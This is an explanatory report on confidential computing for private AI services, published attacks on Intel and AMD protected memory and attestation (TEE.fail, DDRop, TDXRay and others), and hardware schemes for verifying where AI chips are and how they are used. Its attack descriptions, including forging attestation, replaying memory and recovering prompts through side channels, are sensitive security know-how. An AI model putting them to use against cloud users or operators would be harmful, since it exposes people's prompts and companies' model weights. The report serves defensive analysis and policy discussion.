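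Providers can also limit each user's requests without learning who the user is. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived PCC token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit could disable the token for one or two months, and in their tests as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day triggered it. These limits prevent large-scale automated misuse, but not a few harmful requests.

Apple could take a stronger measure by using the long-lived token in each encrypted request, which could let it block an abusive device without identifying the owner. Apple says it does not currently use the token this way. It would first need to turn on the signature check that the researchers found inactive, or attackers could get around the block.

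Neither solution helps much with misuse that only becomes apparent over time. Meta's servers process each request independently, so a classifier can use the history of one conversation but not the same person's other conversations. Someone could split a harmful project across several conversations that each look innocent. After an incident, the provider would have no stored conversations to investigate.

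These limits mattered less when private services did only narrow jobs such as summarising messages. Incognito Chat accepts almost any question, and Apple opened its PCC model to outside developers in 2026, so both companies must now handle a much wider range of requests.

A provider could let its classifiers send flagged conversations to human reviewers. Researchers could find this exception to confidentiality in the published code, and users could decide whether to accept it. But every false alarm would expose an innocent person's conversation, and if the classifiers were unpublished, outsiders could not measure how often that happened.

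## How has confidential computing been broken?

A GPU in confidential mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU beside it, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU's part of the protection. Some attacks required fitting a device between the CPU and its memory, while others required only control of the host's software, which every cloud operator has. Researchers stole keys that sign attestation reports, read the memory of protected machines and recovered prompts. They did not break the GPU's hardware, but by forging the CPU's attestation report they could run GPU work without protection and still pass the checks.

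### The weakness behind the memory attacks

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a protected virtual machine's data in the server's memory modules. But the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, and the CPU can't reliably detect when it reads back an older ciphertext instead of the latest one it wrote.

Suppose a hospital's program keeps a test result at a fixed address and overwrites it for each patient. At that address, "yes" always becomes 7F3A and "no" always becomes C214. Someone who records the traffic between the CPU and its memory sees this:

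7F3A, C214, C214, 7F3A

The observer has no key but can tell that the first and fourth patients had the same result. If the observer also knows that the first patient tested positive, they can read all four results.

The observer could also change a result. After the program writes 7F3A for the fourth patient, the observer puts the old C214 back. The CPU decrypts it without an error, and the program reads "no". To prevent this, the memory protection would need freshness, a guarantee that the CPU always reads the latest data it wrote.

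Real ciphertext comes in blocks of 16 bytes. A block of ordinary text has far too many possible values to list, so an observer can't read a prompt this way. But programs that use a secret key often store intermediate results that have only a few possible values and depend on a few bits of the key. An observer who learns to recognise those values can reconstruct the key.

Intel once had stronger memory encryption in the PC version of SGX, which protects a single program, or enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe the server version as a step back, which Intel took to raise the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

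### WireTap and Battering RAM

In autumn 2025, two groups attacked servers that used DDR4, an older generation of memory. Both placed an interposer between the processor and the memory, one to observe the traffic and the other to interfere with it.

WireTap recorded ciphertext and matched it to known values, as in the hospital example. It extracted an SGX attestation key, which an attacker could use to forge reports that appear to come from a genuine enclave. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, estimates that the set-up costs about $1,000.

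Battering RAM cost less than $50 and could alter the traffic. It made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker could put old ciphertext back or move it elsewhere. The attacker could then access the unencrypted contents of SGX enclaves and falsify the attestation of virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked with the University of Birmingham, the attack leaves no trace. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, an attack by the same team in 2024, but Battering RAM got around their start-up checks by becoming active only after the checks had finished.

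### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an attack they named TEE.fail. The attacker has to attach an interposer to a memory module and control the server's operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and a hobbyist's skills.

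Researchers needed to record only one signing operation on fully updated Intel servers to extract the key that a CPU uses to certify its attestation reports. The servers had the status "UpToDate", which means that Intel knows of no missing security updates, so a customer would have had no warning.

On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, the researchers extracted a different kind of key, which a program inside a confidential virtual machine used for signing. These chips have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext, but an interposer can still read it from the wires. The program followed expert advice for preventing timing attacks by making its running time independent of the key. That precaution doesn't help if the ciphertext reveals the values the program uses.

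Chuang and colleagues then attacked services that depend on these protections:

- BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem, processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.
- Secret Network runs private contracts on a blockchain. The researchers took one machine's private key straight from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

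The second attack did not involve a forged report, so protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough. An attacker with an interposer can also target the application's keys.

### Why one stolen key can vouch for other machines

A customer verifies an attestation report by checking its signature and the chain of certificates that links it to Intel, without seeing the machine itself. The stolen key is a link in that chain, and because it is just a number, it works on any computer. Anyone with a copy can sign reports for any number of machines that have no protection at all, and can fill in whatever software measurements the customer expects. SGX and TDX rely on the same kind of key, so its theft defeats both.

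The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without stealing a key from any GPU. An NVIDIA report shows that a GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but not which computer will receive the customer's prompt. The customer relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to link the GPU to that computer, and on the CPU's report to show that this software is the right version. If the CPU's report is forged, any other software could be running in its place.

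In the demonstration, one computer presented a genuine report from another computer's GPU as if that GPU were its own. This let two applications pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. One hosted notebooks for writing and running code, and the other was a front end for a language model.

Even with a real GPU in confidential mode, an operator who had taken over the CPU side could have read the prompts before they reached the GPU.

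An attacker could steal a model company's weights in the same way, because a key service that accepts a forged report will send the attacker the key that decrypts the entire model.

### DDRop

The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed one that interferes with it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes a small board that blocks chosen writes to DDR5 memory, so the old ciphertext stays in place and the CPU accepts it, like the restored C214 in the hospital example.

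The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the board in minutes. The attacker needs physical access only once. After that, the attack needs only software, but the attacker must control the host's operating system and start-up firmware. The board runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say DDRop is the first such attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read it. They blocked writes that Intel's trusted firmware makes when it sets up a page table, which gave them control of the table, much as the Rowhammer attackers gained control of page tables on GPUs. Their own virtual machine could then access any part of the server's memory.

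The attackers used this to turn on debug mode in another customer's protected machine, which lets the host read the machine's memory. They could only overwrite the setting with effectively random data, so each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They copied the memory and then restored the original data. The victim's attestation status did not change, so a key service that checks whether debugging is off would not have detected the attack.

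In another demonstration, the attackers started a virtual machine with their own software and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The trusted firmware then issued a valid report with the false measurement. Unlike an attack that uses a stolen key to fake a protected machine, this one uses a real protected machine running the wrong software. A list of approved CPUs would not expose it if the machine's CPU was on the list.

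TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds check values to the encrypted memory. This mode stops the debug attack, because that attack requires tampering with data encrypted under another machine's key. Attackers can still falsify their own machine's measurement, since that data is encrypted under their own key. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on SEV-SNP, but the researchers forged attestation only on TDX.

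### Recovering prompts from the host

An operator can attack a protected machine without opening the server. The host's software still manages the virtual machine's memory and decides when it runs, and the two share the CPU's caches. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) used this to record which pieces of memory a TDX machine was accessing, to within 64 bytes. The attacker needed no physical access and no help from anyone inside the protected machine. The attack leaked the pattern of accesses, while the memory itself stayed encrypted.

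That pattern is enough to recover a prompt, because the service looks up pieces of the text in a token table. Adiletta and Sunar had exploited similar tables in ordinary programs, as had Weiss and colleagues. Hornetz and colleagues showed that running the program in a confidential virtual machine doesn't prevent such attacks by the host.

The attacker first has to learn where the entries are by sending prompts to the service and observing the machine. For Llama 3.2, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this took about six hours, and the results remained valid until the program restarted. With these results, the attacker needed to observe a user's prompt only once.

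The researchers tried to recover 500 questions from a public collection, and used another language model to pick out the question from the recovered fragments. They scored each result as follows:

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed ÷ length of the longer text)

A 50-character question with one wrong letter would score 98%. Another test measured how often details from 500 invented personal profiles appeared exactly as written in the raw output.

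| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Users would barely notice the attack. While it ran, converting a question to tokens took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3.

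Both models had 1 billion parameters and ran on the CPU, in a virtual machine with a single processor core. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would also work with the model on a GPU, because services usually convert the text on the CPU. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test it or try the attack on a server that handles many prompts at once. The attacker also has to know the model's vocabulary, but companies that fine-tune a public model normally keep its public vocabulary.

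This attack is a more immediate worry for a confidential AI service than the interposer attacks, because the attacker needs only the access a cloud operator already has and gets the user's words without defeating the GPU's firewall.

### Defences against observation by the host

A service can stop this leak by making its memory accesses independent of the text. Hornetz and colleagues tested a data-oblivious map, a table in which every lookup produces the same kind of access pattern whatever the entry. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds per token, which is little compared with the time a model needs to answer a short prompt. They expect that a more efficient design is possible for long prompts.

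The table needs entries of a fixed size. Smaller entries make it faster but exclude long tokens. In a sample of more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, a 16-byte limit excluded 0.045% of tokens, while an 8-byte limit excluded about 10%.

An easier change is to use a secret random value to arrange an ordinary table, so the attacker can't predict its layout. The researchers consider this incomplete because another attack might not need the layout. Software inside the virtual machine could also watch for the unusual interruptions that the observation causes. In future hardware, Intel could let customers prevent the host from blocking parts of their memory while the virtual machine runs, and could change the caches so the host can't detect what the virtual machine has used.

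Intel leaves the problem to developers. In its security notice *TDXRay* (2026), Intel writes that software inside the protected machine can prevent the leak by following the company's side-channel guidance. That is true of the table lookup, but developers have to find and rewrite every part of a program whose memory accesses depend on secrets, and a valid attestation report doesn't show whether they have.

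AMD took much the same position on SNPeek, a toolkit for observing SEV-SNP machines from the host. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) classed the toolkit's techniques as known and out of scope. AMD also pointed out that its Zen 5 chips can hide ciphertext and performance counters from the host, which blocks two of the ways to observe these machines.

### Flaws that open the whole machine to the host

Researchers have also found ways for the host to completely defeat the protection on AMD processors. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, exploits how the processor sets up its internal memory connections at startup. A malicious host could read and change the memory of protected machines and forge their attestation reports, and the attack worked every time.

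Another software-only attack followed in September. *Mior* (2026) describes how a host can redirect the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks then pass even though the processor has not set up critical memory protections. As with Fabricked, the host can read and modify protected memory or forge reports.

*SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, exploits data that remains in a CPU cache after use. Software with administrator rights could recover some of a protected machine's internal state, partly because AMD's fixes for earlier attacks of this type left gaps.

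These attacks require no special equipment, and someone who breaks into a cloud company's administrative systems could carry them out remotely. Chipmakers can often correct such flaws with new firmware. AMD (2026) released fixes in May for several flaws affecting SEV-SNP and its security processor, and Intel (2026) did the same in August for high-severity flaws in its TDX firmware. A customer benefits only if the operator installs the update and the customer checks for it in the attestation report.

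### The vendors' responses

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Interposer on DDR5 memory, control of the host | Intel attestation keys, application keys on Intel and AMD | Out of scope, no fix planned by AMD |
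| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief visit to fit an interposer, control of the host | Memory of TDX machines, false TDX measurements | Disclosure coordinated with Intel and AMD |
| Flaw in AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Physical access | Possible control of the security processor | Out of scope, but fixed in firmware |
| SNPeek, 2026 | Control of the host | Patterns of activity | Known and out of scope |
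| TDXRay, 2026 | Control of the host | Prompts | Left to software developers |
| SKYFALL, 2026 | Control of the host | Internal state of SEV-SNP machines | Public vulnerability number assigned |

"Out of scope" means the vendor never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that interposer attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation.

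Vendors sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but released new firmware as an additional layer of defence. The reason seems to be mostly practical, since AMD could fix this flaw in firmware but can't fix the memory encryption that way.

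### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD designed these protections for servers in guarded data centres, where the operator is responsible for physical security. Under that assumption, confidential computing still gives substantial protection. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely can't attach a device to a memory module, and a dishonest employee with an administrator's password may have no access to the building. An attacker who does get in has to reach the right server, install the device unnoticed and control the host's software as well. It would also be hard for a CPU to defend every component around it against someone with tools and physical access.

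The objection is that cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want to trust them, but also run the data centres and employ the guards. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the interposer attacks need physical access but replies, "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues note that technicians or contractors could fit a device, that someone could tamper with hardware during delivery, and that authorities could compel a company to give them access.

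The disagreement arises partly because people use the technology in different ways. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. The operator may be a stranger who could profit from cheating, and the machine is not in a guarded building. For these networks, a security promise that excludes physical attacks doesn't protect against the operator, who is the most likely attacker.

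A company that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider is in a better position, since the provider would risk its whole business by fitting interposers to customers' servers. But the data centre's guards can't prevent attacks that use keys stolen from other servers. An attacker can buy a server with the same type of CPU, extract its key at home and forge reports to impersonate a machine in the data centre. Only checking which CPU signed the report would help.

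When the equipment for these attacks seemed to cost $170,000, operators of these services could argue that the attacks were practical only in a laboratory, but the actual cost of $159 plus labour is no obstacle to anyone who wants a company's model weights.

### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, some services began to check that a machine is in a known facility. Chuang and colleagues describe this, and also a stricter version in which only individually approved CPUs may receive secrets. A check of the stricter kind could work like this:

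1. Someone the users trust visits the facility, or relies on the cloud company's records, and lists the identity of every CPU there.
2. When a machine asks for a secret, such as the key to a model's weights, it presents its attestation report. The certificates identify the CPU whose key stands behind the signature.
3. The key service verifies the signature and the software measurements, and then looks for the CPU on the list.
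4. If the CPU is not on the list, the service refuses, even if everything else in the report is valid.

This defeats an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud machines in Private Cloud Compute and Meta's log of permitted CPUs use the same idea. Apple also requires attestation from two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key is no longer enough.

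The list does not help if the attacker works inside the approved facility. A technician there could extract the key of a listed CPU, or use DDRop to falsify a measurement on it. Users also have to trust whoever compiles the list. If the cloud company compiles it, users are again trusting the operator.

Attestation may also fail to show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into diversion attacks, in which the user's software verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a compromised one. A single compromised machine could therefore endanger users of sound ones. Designers try to prevent this by tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection, but the researchers tested seven ways of doing so and none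 stopped the attack. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for internet protocols, is using formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has the intended properties) as it develops a new standard for attested connections.

### Better memory protection

A lasting defence against interposers needs encryption that never produces the same output twice and a way to detect old data. One method is to give each piece of memory a version number that increases with every write. The CPU would mix this number into the encryption, so the same data would look different each time it was written. It would also reject any data with an old number.

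The difficulty is the amount of memory in a server. If every 64 bytes needed an 8-byte version number, the numbers for one terabyte would take up this much space:

1 TB ÷ 64 × 8 = 125 GB

That is far too much to store inside the CPU. The numbers would have to go into the same exposed memory, along with more numbers to protect them, and a single read could require several checks. Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong guarantees with large memories needs more research.

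Until then, developers can protect a few especially sensitive values in software. In remarks that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, the researchers suggest storing a changing 64-bit counter next to each 64 bits of secret data, so that the ciphertext does not repeat. This doubles the space the data takes up and would hinder an interposer that only reads memory traffic. It does not provide freshness, so an attacker using DDRop could still make the CPU read an old value.

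TDX's cryptographic integrity mode is already available and worth turning on because it protects customers' machines from the debug attack. But existing servers will not get a complete fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

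## What do hardware-based governance schemes need a chip to prove?

Attestation gives a customer evidence about a machine that another company owns. A government could use the same kind of evidence to check on the owner. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, TSMC in Taiwan made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023. Chips are also much harder to copy or hide than software, so some AI rules may be easier to enforce through chips than through models.

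The most immediate use of these schemes is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some get there anyway. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to TechSpot, when Congress took up the problem in 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had no information about where the chips were. The schemes could also support an international agreement on AI, since each country would want evidence that the others were complying.

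A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware to help enforce or verify a rule about how the chip is used. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by the US think tank CNAS (2024), argued that such mechanisms could be more precise than broad export bans, which are hard to enforce and may push buyers towards suppliers outside the United States. With secure hardware in place, a government could change an export rule through a software update.

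Most proposals involve one or more of these functions:

| Function | Claim to prove | Secret or sensor | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A secret key in the chip, and the server's clock | The chipmaker or a regulator |
| Type of work | The chip did, or did not do, a certain kind of computation | Activity counters or memory records, and a key to sign them | A regulator, or inspectors from another country |
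| Licence | The owner has current permission to use the chip | The licence issuer's signing key, and a usage counter in the chip | The chip |
| Connections | The chip exchanges data at full speed only with approved chips | Keys by which chips recognise each other, and a speed limit on other links | The chips |

Location checks and work records only produce evidence, which someone still has to act on. Licences and connection limits take effect automatically, which makes them more powerful and more controversial.

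### Showing where a chip is

A satellite navigation receiver would be a poor solution, because data centres are indoors and the owner could feed the receiver false signals. Most proposals instead measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the signature.
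3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 300 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which are roughly 2,000 km or more away. A reply after 15 milliseconds gives a limit of 2,250 km, which does not rule them out.

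Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit. The server can't rely on this, because an owner could use a faster radio link.

Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The server can therefore try many times and keep the fastest reply. This method can confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it can't prove that it is in a forbidden one.

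The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took 100 milliseconds, the limit would be 15,000 km, which covers most of the world. The server could subtract the signing time only if it knew the shortest time in which the chip could sign, and each millisecond of uncertainty would add 150 km to the limit.

TechSpot reports that the former engineer Tim Fist expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so one extra millisecond of delay could make the result inconclusive for a chip there.

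The limit applies to whatever device produced the signature. Putting a decoy computer near the server doesn't help the owner if the decoy has to forward each random number to a distant chip, because the signal still travels the full distance. But if the owner can copy the chip's secret key into the decoy, the decoy can answer by itself and the chip can be anywhere. The same problem arises if ordinary software on the host answers instead of the chip, because the test then locates the software.

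A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still pass the check. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, which concern countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

### Showing what kind of work a chip did

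An agreement might limit the size of training runs but not restrict inference. Inspectors would then need to know what each chip had been doing, preferably without seeing anyone's prompts or weights.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for large training runs:

1. From time to time, each chip records a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
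3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the hashes they find.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each hash, and the inspectors check by repeating small parts of that run.

The inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose that a country has 100,000 chips, that a secret training run used 1,000 of them, and that each of those chips kept a hash from the run. If the inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is:

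1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights, but repeating part of a training run requires the weights and the training data. The two sides would need a computer they both trusted.

Current chips don't keep records that an inspector could rely on. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's activity counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. They studied what an outsider could still learn by giving the GPU puzzles and timing the answers:

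1. The outsider sends puzzles containing fresh random values, so that nobody can prepare answers in advance.
2. The GPU solves them and returns a hash of the results.
3. The outsider checks the hash and subtracts the expected network delay from the time taken.
4. After many rounds, the outsider compares the average time with a limit. If the GPU should manage at least two rounds per second, for example, the average must be half a second or less.

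A GPU that is busy with something else tends to answer late. Monfared and colleagues used several kinds of puzzle because each tests a different part of the chip. Some need many calculations at once, while others need a long sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Another kind uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in language models. A further test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

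The researchers describe the results as rough indicators rather than proof. The puzzles can show that a chip has spare capacity or is busy, but not whether it is running training or inference. Some puzzles also use a lot of power.

Monitoring also conflicts with confidentiality, because an inspector timing a workload would use much the same signal as an attacker timing another tenant's work on the same chip. NVIDIA turns off performance counters in confidential mode, and these are the kind of measurements a regulator would want.

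Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that could reduce this conflict. It places a secure processor next to the accelerator and encloses both in a tamper-resistant case. The secure processor can observe the accelerator's work in detail, decide whether it complies with the rules, and report only that decision, so nobody outside has to see the underlying data.

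Because the secure processor runs ordinary software, governments could change the rules without replacing the chips. The design is meant for international agreements, and its developers extended it in a series of papers in 2025. Its physical protection should be strong enough that even an expert attacker cannot bypass the check without permanently disabling the device.

### Running only with a licence

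A chip could stop working, or slow down, unless its owner had a valid licence. In 2024 a RAND report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms described one version, called offline licensing because the chip does not need an internet connection. A design of this kind could work as follows:

1. The owner asks for a licence and gives the chip's identity and a fresh random number from the chip.
2. The licence issuer, such as the chipmaker or a regulator, signs a licence for that chip and a certain amount of use.
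3. The chip checks the signature and adds the permitted amount to an internal counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The chip needs only the issuer's public key, which doesn't have to be secret but must be impossible to replace. The issuer must keep its signing key secret, because anyone with a copy could license every smuggled chip.

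A stolen chip keeps working until its licence runs out. If each licence allowed 2,160 hours of use, a chip smuggled just after a renewal could run continuously for another 90 days. Shorter licences would reduce this time but give owners more work and a higher risk of accidental shutdown.

Whoever issues the licences can disable every chip by refusing to renew them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a chip could require approval from several parties, so that no single government had this power. This would suit an international agreement, but one party might then be able to block everyone's licences by refusing to cooperate.

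The same paper proposes building thousands of small security blocks across each future chip. Each block would check the licence separately, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. An earlier design by the same researchers uses the security hardware that chips already have. That design would be quicker to introduce, but a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it at a single point.

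### Limiting how chips connect

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. The RAND report also proposed selling chips in fixed sets, in which each chip communicates at full speed only with the others in its set. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, includes the same idea, along with limits on data speed between chips.

If each training step exchanges an update as large as the model's weights, training Llama-3-70B requires moving 140 GB per step. This takes about 0.27 seconds at the 510 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured between two linked B300s. If the rules allowed only 1 GB per second between sets, it would take 140 seconds, and training across several sets would be very slow.

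Limiting the data rate between sets affects inference less if the whole model fits within one set, because prompts and answers are small. But a service that splits prefill and decode between machines must also send KV caches between them. A limit of 1 GB per second would be too low for the 7.5 GB per second that Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured with an older-style model, while newer models need roughly a tenth of that and would just fit. The limit would therefore have to change as models change, and also as training methods change, because researchers are developing ones that exchange data less often.

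Fixed speed limits have a precedent. In 2022 NVIDIA made the A800 for China, a version of the A100 whose links ran at 400 GB per second instead of 600, to comply with US rules at the time. A year later the US government tightened the rules to cover the A800. A fixed set would be more selective, because its chips would keep their full speed with one another.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the same functions could verify how a group of chips is connected and help protect the weights from theft. Existing attestation leaves out the NVLink routes between GPUs, so it does not verify how the chips are connected.

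### Existing chips and new ones

Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can already sign attestation reports, and the same components are enough for a basic location check. According to rebuilding.tech, timing-based location checks could start soon, while some other mechanisms may need years of research to be secure. Supporters of location checks, including Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also point to working demonstrations on the H100.

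A simple form of licensing might also need only new firmware. Thousands of separate licence checks, trustworthy records of a chip's work, and flexHEG's secure processor and case would need new hardware, so they would not cover chips already in use.

CNAS recommends starting with hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, which is easier to make than hardware that resists all tampering. Such hardware is enough if inspectors regularly visit the chips, but not if the owner has hidden them. In a second report, CNAS (2024) proposed public funding for research and suggested encouraging chipmakers by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

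### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a version on 15 May. The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to verify the chips' location before exporting them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. CSIS notes that the bill does not require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) and does not cover consumer hardware.

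The bill allows several ways of checking location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, lists data centre inspections, written statements from companies, and signals from the chips. A company could therefore comply without any new function in the chip, but a written statement is much weaker evidence than a signed and timed reply.

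Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill who has designed chips, originally wanted to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence.

The Act had not become law by mid-November 2026. It was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House had already passed its version. The two chambers have to agree on a final text. Lawmakers and campaigners thought recent news about NVIDIA had improved the chances of new chip legislation, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

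### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA began offering a monitoring service that it now calls Fleet Intelligence. A program on the host sends information about each GPU, such as its power use, temperature and settings, to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Customers could choose whether to install the program, and NVIDIA has released its source code so that they can see what it does.

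The service uses this information and communication delays to judge whether a GPU is in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can also verify a GPU's identity and integrity through attestation. daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization* says this attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes Hopper chips such as the H100.

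On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use the results in BIS audits, and NVIDIA will continue to visit sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider programme as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

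Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the hundreds of thousands in NVIDIA's own cloud. A smuggler would not install it. It is mainly useful for confirming where honest customers' chips are, so that inspectors can concentrate on chips that don't report. That works only if NVIDIA and BIS know which chips should be reporting, and if someone visits the sites of those that don't.

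### The dispute over built-in controls

NVIDIA distinguishes software that a customer installs from controls built into a chip. When it introduced its monitoring service, it said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, had argued that a secret or remote control creates a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit and that the chip's owner can't remove. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design for encryption with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He didn't object to tools like those for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls them.

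China raised a similar concern. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were ready for use. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

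Other critics expect a tracking law to damage sales of American chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the argument that foreign governments may avoid chips they think the United States can monitor, in which case the tracking would achieve little. The H20 episode gives this some support, since just proposing a tracking law caused a dispute. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to discourage them from buying the H20.

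In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Foster says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account.

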